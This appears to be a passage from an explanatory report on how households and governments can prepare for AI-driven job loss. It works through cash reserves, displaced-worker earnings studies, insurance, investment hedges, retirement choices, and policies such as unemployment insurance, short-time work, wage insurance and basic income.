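Suppose a danger begins when AI can complete tasks that take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours, and the protection takes two years to prepare. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it will grow about a hundredfold in those two years, so the trigger for starting preparation should be set at roughly 20 hours. AI has already passed that level. With the slower doubling time of 196.5 days from METR's full record, the trigger would be about 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks, which AI has not yet reached. When a trend moves this fast, a trigger set close to the danger leaves too little time to prepare any protection with a long lead time, and whether there is still time to wait can depend on which trend is used.

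A trigger set to go off early gives more false alarms. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a lasting fall in employment begins this year, and the chosen statistic gives an alarm in 90% of years when such a fall is under way and in 10% of years when it isn't. The chance of a real alarm this year is then 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5%, and the chance of a false one is 0.95 × 0.1, or 9.5%, so only about one alarm in three would be real.

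The ministry could wait for alarms in two consecutive years before acting. If the errors in each year are independent, 81% of these double alarms would be real. But the ministry would lose a year of warning, and it would miss 19% of real falls at that point, up from 10%. It would do better to prepare after the first alarm and start payments after the second. To prepare, it could check its payment system and update its lists of who would qualify, which costs little if the alarm is false. The payments could stop on a set date unless parliament renews them.

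## What a household can protect

A household has to start saving before it sees any sign of trouble, because a job can end with a month's notice and a useful reserve takes years to build. Savings can cover a period without work, but they are far too small to make up for a lasting cut in pay. How well a household copes with a lasting cut depends more on its fixed expenses and what work its members can do next.

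### A cash reserve

Suppose a worker takes home 3,600 a month, in any currency, and is the only earner in a household with essential costs of 3,000. The worker loses the job, takes nine months to find another and receives unemployment benefits of 1,200 a month for the first six. To get through without borrowing, the household needs savings of

9 × 3,000 − 6 × 1,200 = 27,000 − 7,200 = 19,800

If it saves 300 a month, and we ignore interest, this takes five and a half years.

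The necessary reserve depends heavily on how long the search takes, since each extra month adds 3,000. Fortune (2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs study that followed more than 20,000 Americans. Those who lost jobs in occupations that technology had disrupted took about a month longer to find new ones. A second earner bringing home 1,500 a month would reduce the reserve to 6,300, but a couple who both work as translators can't count on this, because both could lose their jobs to the same change.

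Economists call saving against such risks *precautionary saving*. In Carroll's (1992) *buffer-stock model*, households want to spend future income now but also fear running out of money. The fear grows as savings shrink, so there is a target level of savings at which the two motives balance. Households save when they are below their target and spend the excess when they are above it.

The savings target rises when people think they are more likely to lose their jobs. *Dissecting Saving Dynamics* (Carroll, Slacalek and Sommer, 2019) found that a model of this kind could match both the 30-year decline in the US saving rate before 2007 and its sharp rise in the recession that followed. Direct tests on survey data have given the theory weaker support, and some found no sign that households behave this way. The model also describes how people save, not how much they should. American workers recently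 estimated, on average, a one-in-five chance of losing their job to AI within two years. If that estimate is too high, the reserve it would lead them to build is also too large.

When a loss of income is permanent, spending must eventually fall by the full amount, but a household with a reserve can cut it gradually, as Carroll (2001) explains in *Precautionary Saving and the Marginal Propensity to Consume out of Permanent Income*. Suppose our worker keeps the job, but pay drops permanently from 3,600 to 2,700 a month. If the household's target is six months' pay, the target falls from 21,600 to 16,200. If the household had reached the old target, it now has 5,400 to spare. Its essential costs exceed the new pay by 300 a month, so the spare money can cover the gap for a year and a half before the household has to live on less.

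Someone who expects their pay to keep falling may have no savings target. *Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving* (Carroll and Shanker, 2025) sets out the conditions for a target to exist, which include being impatient enough relative to expected income growth. A translator who expects fees to fall every year may not meet that condition, and would then have reason to keep saving past any fixed number of months.

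Brookings, a research organisation in Washington, cites work by the economist Raj Chetty suggesting that people with savings suffer less distress after losing a job, search for longer and find jobs that suit them better. The first two effects are easy to believe, because someone with rent due and no savings takes whatever job is on offer. The third is harder to establish, since people with savings also tend to have better qualifications.

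### The next job may pay less

If the next job pays 900 a month less than the old one, the household loses 900 × 12 × 10 = 108,000 in pay over ten years. That is more than five times the reserve, which it has already spent on the job search.

A cut of 900 from 3,600 is 25%, close to the share of earnings that long-serving workers in Pennsylvania lost after losing their jobs in the 1980s. *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) is the classic study of *displaced workers*, people who lose their jobs when an employer closes or cuts staff. It uses official records of quarterly earnings from 1974 to 1986. Its 6,435 displaced workers had been with the same firm since at least 1974 and left between 1980 and 1986, after the firm's workforce had shrunk by 30% or more.

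Jacobson and colleagues compared displaced workers with people who kept their jobs throughout, because a displaced worker also loses the raises that would have come later. The workers who left at the end of 1981 had earned $2,804 a year less than the stayers during the 1970s, and by 1986 they earned $8,008 less. The estimated loss is the difference, about $5,200 a year. The fall in the displaced workers' own pay was less than half of that.

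The table gives results from their fuller model, as a percentage of what the workers earned in 1979.

| Group | Loss in first year | Loss in fifth year |
|---|---|---|
| All displaced workers | 40% | 27% |
| Primary metals | 58% | 40% |
| Wholesale and retail trade | 43% | 29% |
| Professional, business and entertainment services | 10% | 14% |
| Finance, insurance and real estate | 18% | 3.5% |
| Workers displaced in Pittsburgh, 1982 | 50% | 34% |
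| Workers displaced in Philadelphia, 1985 | 28% | 19% |

If the losses continued until age 65, they would be worth about $80,000 per worker in 1987 dollars. Only about $20,000 of this had built up by 18 months after the job loss, when almost everyone had found steady work. Even if unemployment caused all of that early loss, it would explain only a quarter of the total, so a reserve that supports a household between jobs protects against the smaller part of the damage.

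These figures may not apply to office workers facing AI. Three-quarters of the displaced workers came from manufacturing, and long-serving employees made up only about 18% of people displaced nationally. Losses were much smaller in finance and professional services, where the jobs look more like those AI affects, though each of those groups included only about 200 people. But the study left out the quarter of long-serving workers who, after leaving their employers, never again had recorded earnings in the state. Counting them as earning nothing would have added about 15 percentage points to the losses.

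More recent evidence shows similar but somewhat smaller losses. *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2020) studied people who lost jobs in Washington state during the 2008–09 recession. Five years later, they were earning about 16% less than similar workers who had kept their jobs, mainly because their hourly pay had dropped and was slow to recover. According to Goldman Sachs, the real earnings of workers displaced by technology grew nearly 10 percentage points less over ten years than those of people who were never displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers.

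Job loss can damage health as well as earnings. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009) matched the work histories of men in Pennsylvania to national death records and found higher death rates among those who had lost long-held jobs.

### Who AI has affected so far

AI seems to have most hurt people who had not yet started their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the Stanford study behind the 19% fall in entry-level employment, used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. So their employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap.

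Employers opened this gap by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly changed. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim this proves AI was the cause. The gap shrinks when they allow for education, and some of the difference between occupations began before ChatGPT. But the gap has kept widening since they first reported it in August 2025, and SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers' hiring in the United States and Britain.

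A 22-year-old graduate looking for office work has no job to lose and usually can't claim benefits based on past earnings, so the household's savings may have to support them through a longer search for work. A 45-year-old accountant is probably safe for now, but if they lost their job, they would be looking for another in a market where employers have become slower to hire, at least for junior roles.

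### Lower fixed commitments

Rent, mortgage and car loan payments stay the same when pay falls, so reducing them protects against a permanent loss of income in a way that savings can't. It also makes the reserve easier to build. If our household moves to a cheaper flat and cuts its essential costs from 3,000 to 2,700 a month, it needs to save 300 less for each month the reserve has to cover.

| | Costs of 3,000 | Costs of 2,700 |
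|---|---|---|
| Reserve needed for nine months | 19,800 | 17,100 |
| Monthly saving | 300 | 600 |
| Time to build the reserve | 66 months | 28.5 months |
| Monthly balance on new pay of 2,700 | −300 | 0 |

The time falls by more than half because the household needs less and saves more. It can also cover its essential costs indefinitely on the lower pay, though with nothing left over.

Before taking on a mortgage, the translator can usefully check whether the household could make the payments on three-quarters of its present income. It makes sense to fill the cash reserve before paying off a mortgage early, because the lender will usually expect the same payment next month however much the borrower has overpaid, and may refuse to lend the money back to someone without a job.

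A household that moves to prepare for a shock may give up a good school or a short commute, and the shock may never come. It loses much less by turning down a larger commitment than by getting out of one it already has, so the best time to apply the test is when a lease ends or a loan is up for renewal.

### What insurance covers

Private insurance covers illness, disability, death and fire well, because these strike customers at different times. Income-protection policies generally pay when illness stops someone from working, but not when clients stop wanting their work. Redundancy policies exist in some countries, but they typically pay for a year at most and exclude job losses the customer could have foreseen.

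An insurer with 10,000 customers, each with a 5% chance of losing their work this year, can expect about 500 claims if the losses are independent, and will almost never face more than 570. If the customers are all translators who lose their work together in one year out of twenty, each customer's risk is still 5%, but in the bad year the insurer faces 10,000 claims, twenty times what its premiums cover. This is a *correlated shock*, and only an institution that can borrow or tax on a large scale can insure people against it. Some governments have tried *wage insurance*, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a lower-paid job.

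Ordinary insurance is still worth keeping. Displaced workers in America have tended to lose their health insurance along with their jobs, and a serious illness during a nine-month job search would use up most households' reserves. The 3,000 of essential costs should include the premiums.

### General and narrow skills

Changing employer lowers earnings even for people who stay in the same line of work. In Pennsylvania, manufacturing workers who found a job in their old industry were still earning 17% less than expected in the fifth year. The shortfall was 19% for those who moved to another manufacturing industry and 38% for those who left manufacturing. Staying in manufacturing mattered far more than staying in the same industry within it, although the workers who left may also have been those no factory would hire.

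Lachowska and colleagues found that about 70% of the displaced workers they studied moved to employers that paid as generously as their old ones, yet the workers' own pay still fell. More than half of the fall came from losing a good *match*, the extra value a worker has to one particular employer, for example through knowing its customers and systems, which doesn't carry over to a new job. A worker who fears displacement therefore gains more from skills that many employers recognise than from becoming indispensable to one.

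Evidence on retraining also supports learning broad skills. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, discussed by one of its researchers in an interview with Harvard (2025), followed people through American public training programmes. Many had been customer service representatives, cashiers or office clerks. Their earnings rose after training whether or not their old occupation was exposed to AI. But among those from exposed occupations, the gain was 29% smaller for people who trained for jobs that use AI heavily than for people who took more general training. Most participants trained before ChatGPT existed, so the result is weak evidence about today's AI courses, but it is still a reason not to pay for a narrow qualification just because it has "AI" in the title.

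Medical translation is a similarly narrow bet. It pays well now but would lose its value if clients came to trust machines with medical texts. A qualification in health administration, for example, would use some of the same knowledge and appeal to employers that don't buy translation. The translator may do best to take on medical work for immediate income while studying for the broader qualification, which would be useful in more possible futures.

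Trades such as plumbing and electrical work are popular alternatives. Schwab Wangers (2026), in *We Can't Weld Our Way Out of an AI Employment Crisis*, objects that advice to "learn a trade" ignores the financial and emotional strain of changing careers. A 45-year-old apprentice with a mortgage may spend several years on a beginner's wage. If AI displaces many office workers, a lot of them will try to enter the trades, which would push down pay there as well.

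### Shares as a hedge against lost wages

If machines do more of the work, more of the income will go to whoever owns the machines. A worker can prepare by owning shares in the companies that own them. In the OBR's scenario, wages fall from 40% of GDP to 20%, and a household with shares would get part of the 20% of GDP that no longer goes to wages. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models this motive. In the model, each household's share of the income from AI depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so households compete to accumulate wealth beforehand.

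The hedge has to be large to do much good. A household that withdraws 4% of its portfolio each year would need 270,000 to replace lost pay of 900 a month, or 10,800 a year. If it had 20,000 in shares and their price doubled, the gain would replace less than two years of that pay. Most people who live on wages can hedge only a small part of their income.

A household's shares may also fail to gain value when it loses wages. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) lists several ways this could happen: competitors may quickly overtake today's leading companies, governments may nationalise windfall profits, and an investor may pick the wrong firm. A fund that holds thousands of companies protects against picking the wrong firm, and partly against today's leaders being overtaken. It does not protect against a heavy tax on profits, or against a new privately owned company taking most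 of the market before the public can buy its shares. However, a tax on profits might pay for benefits that the household receives, which would offset at least part of its loss on the shares.

A hedge is supposed to pay when the loss occurs, so what matters is how wages and shares move together.

| What happens | The household's wages | A broad share fund | AI shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces workers and today's firms profit | Fall | Rises | Rise strongly |
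| AI replaces workers but new firms or taxes take the profit | Fall | Uncertain | May fall |
| AI disappoints | Hold up | May fall | Fall sharply |
| A financial crash causes a recession | May fall | Falls | Fall sharply |

The third row is tolerable, because a household that keeps its wages can afford to lose money on its insurance. The last row is dangerous, and a mild version of it occurred in autumn 2026. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November and stood about 12% below its October record. *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reported that the main index of chip makers had lost a quarter of its value over October and November. If our household had put its 19,800 into chip shares, it would have had 14,850 left, enough, together with benefits, to cover a little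 over seven months instead of nine.

So the cash reserve should stay in cash, and a household should buy shares only with money it won't need for years. People who work in the AI industry should be especially careful about owning AI shares, because they could lose both their job and their portfolio in one bad year. The case for owning capital is about decades, so two months of falling prices don't refute it, but they show that a household can be right about the technology and still have to sell when prices are low.

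### What interest rates suggest about AI

*Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2024), by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish, argues that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise, whether AI turns out well or badly. Real rates depend on how keen people are to save. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save today, and people who expect to be dead have even less. In either case, borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

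Economists often write the relationship as

*r* = *ρ* + *γg* + *m*

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is impatience, *g* is expected growth in spending per person, *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, and *m* is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. With *ρ* at 1%, *γ* at 1, growth of 1% and no danger, the rate is 2%. If people expect growth of 10%, it becomes 11%. If growth stays at 1% but they see a 5% yearly chance of extinction, it becomes 7%.

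Actual long-term rates have been far below these levels. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* cites the 1.6% real rate on 30-year loans to the US government in May 2023 as evidence against early AGI. According to Chow and colleagues, either transformative AI is not close, or the markets are badly wrong and somebody can profit from the error.

The markets may well be wrong. Thirty-year rates also depend on ageing populations, central banks and government debt, which can hide a change in expectations about AI. An investor who is sure of AGI by 2035 may have to sit through years of losses before the bet pays, and one who bets on extinction could not spend any winnings afterwards. The 2023 rate also predates recent progress, so it doesn't show what investors think now. The argument is best read as evidence of what people with money at stake believed, and investors have no better record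 than anyone else at predicting unprecedented change.

AI may make society richer but leave some workers poorer. Someone who expects to share in the boom can reasonably save less, but a translator who expects it to end demand for translation should save more. Borrowing heavily to profit from the markets' supposed mistake would be even worse than saving too little, because the loan could fall due before the boom arrives.

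Supposedly safe investments can also lose value. If real rates rose from 1.6% to 4.6%, an inflation-linked bond that makes a single payment in 30 years would lose about 58% of its market value. Bonds that mature soon would lose far less.

### Bets a household can take back

Some preparations are easy to reverse if the forecast behind them proves wrong, and keeping that option is worth paying for.

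| Choice | Cost if the change comes late or never | How easily the household can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep nine months' costs in cash | Lower returns than on shares | Within days |
| Study in the evenings and keep the job | Fees and free time | At any point, minus the fees |
| Turn down a larger mortgage | A smaller home | Easily, unless prices rise |
| Stop pension contributions | Lost growth and any employer's contribution | It can restart, but the missed years are gone |
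| Leave an exposed career | Lower pay and lost seniority | With difficulty, if employers are hiring less |
| Retire early | Years of pay, and more years to live on savings | With difficulty, since older people struggle to find new jobs |
| Borrow to buy AI shares | Interest, and possibly the home | Not at all after a forced sale |

Some people have already changed careers in response to AI. SmarterArticles' *Mass AI Job Losses Have Not Arrived* (2026), a blog post that draws on reports in the *Guardian* and the *Globe and Mail*, describes an American software engineer who joined the police because AI had taken the fun out of coding and corporate work no longer felt secure. It also describes a former advertising producer who now acts and works as a barista, and a Toronto marketing specialist who started a window and door repair company and uses an AI system to run much of its administration.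 *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* (Yoder, 2026) describes a marketing student who became a primary school teacher after watching ChatGPT do the tasks of his summer internship.

Nobody knows how many people have done this. More than 60% of white-collar workers in one North American survey said they would consider a skilled trade, but that doesn't show how many will take one up. Teachers of Tomorrow, an American training programme, had 30% more applications in 2026 than in 2025, and its chief executive says many applicants feared for their old jobs.

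We can estimate the cost of such a move for our example household. Suppose the worker could leave today, without a gap, for a secure job that pays 900 a month less. The alternative is to stay until the old job ends, then search for nine months and take the same lower-paid job. During the search, the worker would receive 7,200 in benefits instead of the 24,300 (9 × 2,700) the new job would pay, a loss of 17,100. Leaving today avoids that loss but gives up 900 for every month the old job would have lasted, so it is better only if the old job would end within 19 months.

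Whether to quit and retrain therefore depends on when the job will disappear, which nobody can predict. For the software engineer, quitting looked like a poor bet. Official projections show employment of American software developers growing by 10% between 2025 and 2035, and their median pay is $135,980. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, more than 90% said AI had not affected employment at their firms in the past three years, and on average they expected it to reduce their headcount by 0.7%. Such projections can be wrong, as the one for translators was, but a person who keeps the job and trains in the evenings doesn't have to bet on them either way.

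Money was rarely the only reason for leaving. One of the Americans, who gave up public relations to study literature, also described burnout, and someone who would rather teach than sell gains from the change even if marketing thrives. A steady loss of hours or fees is a better reason to change occupation than a prediction in a newspaper, because displaced workers' earnings in Pennsylvania began to slip about three years before they lost their jobs. A Canadian graphic designer who became a personal trainer in 2023 said AI was already devaluing his work.

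### Retirement

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. "I do not save for retirement right now," he said in a podcast interview in October 2026. Wilkins (2026), in *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement*, reports that Soares hasn't contributed to his pension for a decade and puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within ten years at over 50%.

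Soares's decision to stop saving for retirement follows from his belief more closely than critics may admit. A 50% chance of extinction over ten years means about 6.7% a year. If that risk stayed constant, the chance of surviving for 30 years would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in eight, and a pension 30 years away would be worth an eighth of its usual value to him. If the danger passed after the first decade, the pension would be worth half. Someone who gives Soares a 50% chance of being right, and sees no such danger if he is wrong, should put the chance of being alive to collect the pension at between 56% and 75%. That may justify saving somewhat less, but it falls far short of justifying saving nothing.

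People can easily underestimate how much they lose when they stop saving. A worker who saves 300 a month for ten years, at a return of 5% after inflation, ends up with about 46,000. If the worker adds nothing more, that grows to about 123,000 over another 20 years at the same return. Someone who skips those ten years and starts saving later can't recover that growth, and may also have missed an employer's contributions.

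Others expect AI to make everyone so rich that pensions become unnecessary. Like the prospect of extinction, this is a reason to save less, but it requires governments or owners to share the wealth, and nobody has promised to. If people survive but wages stagnate or fall, a pension is worth more than usual. Retirement savings also do well if little changes. They are wasted only if money no longer matters, and a household that saved too much would have little to regret if everyone became rich.

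Retiring early can be the opposite mistake. *AI may be nudging some older workers into early retirement, study finds* (Diamant, 2026) describes Boston College research in which workers over 55 in jobs exposed to AI were leaving them more often than before ChatGPT. *More tech workers are retiring early* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that some people in technology would rather stop working than learn another set of tools. Figures on departures can't show how many of these people had a choice. For those who do, retiring five years early at 2,000 a month uses up 120,000 of savings, and they also miss five years of contributions. Moving to shorter hours instead, where an employer allows it, can make it easier to return to full-time work later.

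### What no household can cover alone

Job loss hurts more when it happens to many people at once. Workers displaced in Pittsburgh in 1982, when unemployment in western Pennsylvania was above 10%, were still losing 34% of their earnings in the fifth year, against 19% for those displaced in Philadelphia in better times. If many people were out of work for a long time, a household's other defences would weaken too. Nine months of savings would not cover a three-year job search, relatives who might have helped may be out of work themselves, and the house would sell for less if many neighbours were also selling.

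Cash can't replace public services either. A family can keep enough drinking water, regular medicines and paper copies of important documents to help for a few days, but it can't run a hospital or a payment system. Private preparation is close to useless against a catastrophe on the scale Soares fears, and the people who worry most about one mostly try to prevent it, as he does.

Many workers in jobs exposed to AI could manage an ordinary job loss. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, rated 356 occupations by their workers' savings, age, transferable skills and local job markets. Of the 37.1 million Americans in the most exposed quarter of occupations, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million were in highly exposed occupations with little capacity to adapt, mostly clerical and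 administrative. The ratings are averages for each occupation, so individual workers may be more or less able to adapt than their rating suggests. Some well-paid lawyers, for example, have no savings.

For a household with nothing to spare, most of the advice above is useless or harmful. Saving 50 a month, it would need 33 years to build a reserve of 19,800. A few hundred in cash is a more sensible aim, because it can pay for a broken boiler without an expensive loan. After that, paying off high-interest debt is better than buying shares, since the return is certain and few investments match it. The household can also check for free which benefits it could claim and how long they take to arrive. Free training that fits around paid work makes sense, but quitting a job to retrain rarely does. The household's safety depends mainly on other people's decisions, though. If the state raised unemployment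 benefit by 300 a month for six months, the household would receive an extra 1,800 when it lost its income, which would take it three years to save.

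## What a state can protect: incomes and public finances

A government can pay a jobless household more than the household could have saved, because it collects from everyone and pays only those who have lost their income. If translators lose their work in a single year, contributions from nurses and plumbers cover part of the loss. A government can also make everyone join, whereas a private insurer selling insurance against losing work to AI would attract mainly people who already feared for their jobs, and would have to charge so much that most others would stay away.

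Governments can also spread a loss over time by borrowing. If a one-year shock costs a government 3% of GDP and it borrows the money at a real interest rate of 2%, it pays only 0.06% of GDP a year in interest. A household that has just lost its income can seldom borrow. But borrowing works poorly when the loss is permanent. If the government borrowed the same amount every year for 20 years, and borrowed to pay the interest too, it would add debt worth about 73% of today's GDP. It therefore has to cover a permanent loss mainly with taxes, and AI may reduce the revenue from those taxes.

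### Payments that need no forecast

An *automatic stabiliser* is a tax or benefit that supports incomes when they fall, without any new decision by the government. If a worker's pay falls by 100, their taxes might fall by 25 and their benefits rise by 35, so the household loses only 40. Stabilisers are well suited to a change whose timing nobody can predict, because they work without anyone having to foresee the fall in income or agree on its cause.

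Unemployment benefits also help people who keep their jobs, because the unemployed can go on spending. According to *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss*, by NELP, an American group that campaigns for workers' rights, each dollar of unemployment benefit generates nearly two dollars of local economic activity. That is plausible in a recession, when shops and factories have spare capacity. The effect would be smaller if AI displaced workers while the rest of the economy was booming.

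The main American protection against lost wages is unemployment insurance, which the states run within federal rules. *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, from the Washington research organisation Equitable Growth, describes large gaps in it. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks, but Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina stop at 12. Florida and Arizona replace less than 15% of average weekly wages. In 2022 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that almost three-quarters of unemployed people who might have qualified had not applied, often because the rules confused them.

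These gaps compound. If only a quarter of eligible workers claim a benefit that replaces 15% of their lost pay, it makes up less than 4% of the wages that all eligible workers lose. If 60% claimed and the benefit replaced 50% of their lost pay, it would make up 30%.

Self-employed translators usually get nothing, since employers' payroll taxes fund the system and they have no employer. New graduates rarely qualify either.

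A federal programme is supposed to add 13 to 20 weeks of unemployment benefits automatically in states with high unemployment. Its triggers have worked so badly that it has played only a small role in helping people through recessions, and Congress has had to pass temporary extensions nine times.

Reformers disagree about who should run unemployment insurance. Third Way, a centrist think tank, wants a national system with a guaranteed minimum benefit and wider eligibility. Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, proposes that unions run both unemployment benefits and retraining. Unions might persuade more people to claim benefits, but few American workers now belong to one, so unions would first have to build much of the organisation needed to run these programmes.

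### Short-time work in Germany

Germany tries to prevent temporary job losses. Under its *short-time work* scheme, an employer with too little work cuts workers' hours instead of dismissing them, and the state replaces 60% of the net pay they lose, or 67% if they have children. A childless worker who takes home €3,000 a month and has their hours halved loses about €1,500, gets €900 back and ends up with €2,400.

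In 2009 German output fell by more than 5%, but unemployment hardly rose. Short-time work covered about 1.4 million people at that year's peak and about six million in April 2020. These figures don't measure how many jobs short-time work saved, since some employers would have kept their staff anyway and German firms had other ways to cut hours.

*Does Short-Time Work Save Jobs?* (Balleer, Gehrke and colleagues, 2016) uses data on German firms and a model of the whole economy to separate two parts of short-time work policy. The permanent rules, which let firms use the scheme whenever demand falls, saved jobs at a reasonable cost. Politicians' decisions to make the scheme more generous during a recession had no effect on employment. Firms can plan around a rule that already exists, which is a good reason to set one up before a shock.

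Short-time work suits a factory whose orders will return. If a translation agency's customers have switched to machines for good, the scheme pays its staff to wait for work that won't return, and may delay their search for other jobs. It could still slow a wave of dismissals, provided the payments have a time limit.

### Paying part of the difference

Wage insurance replaces part of the pay that people lose when their next job pays less than their last one, a loss that unemployment benefits do not cover. The United States has tried it within Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for people who lose their jobs because of international trade. Most participants had to train and received unemployment benefits for longer. Workers aged 50 or over could instead take a lower-paid job and receive up to half the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years.

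In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) used the age limit to measure the offer's effect. Someone who loses a job at 50 is much like someone who loses it at 49, so a sudden jump in employment at 50 probably comes from the rules. They linked government records for 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms.

Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work. To separate this effect from that of wage insurance, Hyman and colleagues measured the same jump among workers whose firms had applied to the programme and been refused. Those workers faced the same disability rules but had no wage insurance, so subtracting their jump from the first one gives an estimate of the effect of wage insurance alone.

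Eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years. This effect faded to zero after four years, but by then eligible workers had earned over $18,000 more in total, not counting the subsidy. That was about 26% more than the $68,630 average for workers just too young to qualify. The gain came mainly from returning to work sooner, as eligible workers spent nearly four months less out of work over the four years.

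The programme also paid for itself, because the government collected more tax and paid less in unemployment benefits. Hyman and colleagues found no sign that the subsidy pushed people into worse jobs. But it didn't help them move into growing industries, which some supporters had hoped for.

This evidence is unusually strong, but it applies most directly to people aged about 50 in a small programme. Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024), a summary by the same researchers, warns that employers might offer lower wages if they knew many applicants would receive a subsidy. In a large scheme, people who return to work sooner might also take jobs that other unemployed people would have got.

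Small eligibility rules can keep a wage subsidy from having much effect. Canada tested a more generous subsidy on a random sample of displaced workers in five cities, paying 75% of the difference between their old and new wages for two years. To qualify, workers had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks. Few managed it, and the measured effects were modest. A German version required people to apply before starting the new job, and few did.

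In the earlier example, a worker's take-home pay fell from 3,600 to 2,700 a month. Wage insurance that covers half the difference for two years would pay that worker 10,800, before any upper limit, which is a tenth of the 108,000 lost over ten years. Wage insurance makes it easier to accept the next job, but it leaves most of a lasting loss uncovered and pays nothing to people who can't find a job.

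### Retraining in randomised trials

Retraining is meant to restore earning power rather than replace lost income. The best evidence on whether it works comes from randomised trials, in which training is offered to people chosen at random.

The largest American trial covered tens of thousands of jobseekers in 28 areas. Fortson, Rotz and colleagues (2017), in *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*, found that personal help from employment staff raised earnings, but that also offering money for training did not raise them further within 30 months. The courses may still have helped, because many people without the offer found training elsewhere, and those who trained gave up months of possible work.

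Programmes that prepare people for a particular industry have done better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomised trials of programmes that select applicants carefully, train them for jobs local employers want to fill, and support them throughout. Earnings rose by 12% to 34%. But most participants were low-paid and had passed screening, so the result may not apply to an experienced accountant, or to a programme that must take everyone.

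Wage insurance may work as well as training with less effort. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) uses records from Virginia and suggests that the two have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings. It also cites a review of many programmes, which found that training and similar help worked less well for older workers, who have fewer years to use a new skill.

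Unlike cash, training also depends on a forecast. Somebody has to predict which jobs will exist when the course ends, and the record of employment forecasts gives little reason to trust them beyond a few years. Short courses tied to actual vacancies reduce the risk of training people for jobs that won't exist.

### Basic income and public ownership

A *universal basic income* is a regular payment to everyone, with no conditions. It supports anyone who loses income, including freelancers and graduates, and no event has to trigger the payments. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) review the research on basic income and its alternatives in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, and find that trials have generally improved people's well-being with little effect on how much they work, but that no country has adopted a permanent scheme.

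One large trial did find that a guaranteed income modestly reduced work. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,000 low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others who received $50 a month. The first group was 2 percentage points less likely to be employed than the second and worked about 1.3 hours a week less. But people who know the money will stop after three years have good reason to keep working, so no trial so far can show what a permanent income would do.

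Cost is the bigger obstacle. Paying about 265 million American adults $1,000 a month would cost $3.2 trillion a year, more than a tenth of GDP. The net cost would be lower, because a well-paid worker whose taxes rose by $12,000 a year would return the full payment. But the government would still have to collect and pay out the $3.2 trillion, even if AI displaced nobody.

Gene Sperling (2026), a former economic adviser to Presidents Clinton and Obama, objects to the aim of basic income as well as its cost. In *On AI*, he argues that its supporters designed it to cope with permanent joblessness instead of preventing it, and that governments should aim for full employment. This is a good objection while AI leaves plenty of useful work for people, but a much weaker one if machines can eventually do nearly every job more cheaply.

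*Universal basic capital* gives people a share of the income from capital instead of a payment funded by taxes. One method is a public fund that owns shares and pays everyone a dividend, as Alaska's fund does with oil money. Growiec and colleagues point out that people must not be able to sell their stake. Otherwise those who needed cash would sell to those who had it, and ownership would become concentrated again.

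A fund that owns a broad range of companies could give everyone the hedge against falling wages that most households can't afford. It would be of little use in an emergency, though, because it takes so long to build. A fund that pays out 4% a year needs $6.6 trillion to give each American adult $1,000 a year. If the government put in 1% of GDP, or about $300 billion, every year and earned a real return of 5%, the fund would reach that size in roughly 15 years. A government could build a fund faster by requiring large companies to hand over some of their shares, but investors would fear further demands.

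The table compares the options. The lead times are rough judgements for a country that has to build or repair the scheme.

| Instrument | What it covers | Lead time | Cost | If little happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | Temporary loss of a job | Months for higher benefits, years for new systems | Rises with claims | Helps in ordinary layoffs and recessions |
| Short-time work | A temporary fall in hours | One to two years | Rises with the hours lost | Costs very little while idle |
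| Wage insurance | Part of a fall in pay, for a limited time | One to two years | Low; the US scheme paid for itself | Helps workers displaced for other reasons |
| Retraining | Skills that employers no longer want | One to several years | High per person | Useful if the courses lead to real vacancies |
| Basic income | Any loss of income | Several years | Very high before taxes recover part of it | Costs just as much |
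| Public capital fund | A lasting shift from wages to profits | Decades, unless companies hand over shares | Money set aside now | Keeps its value and can pay for something else |

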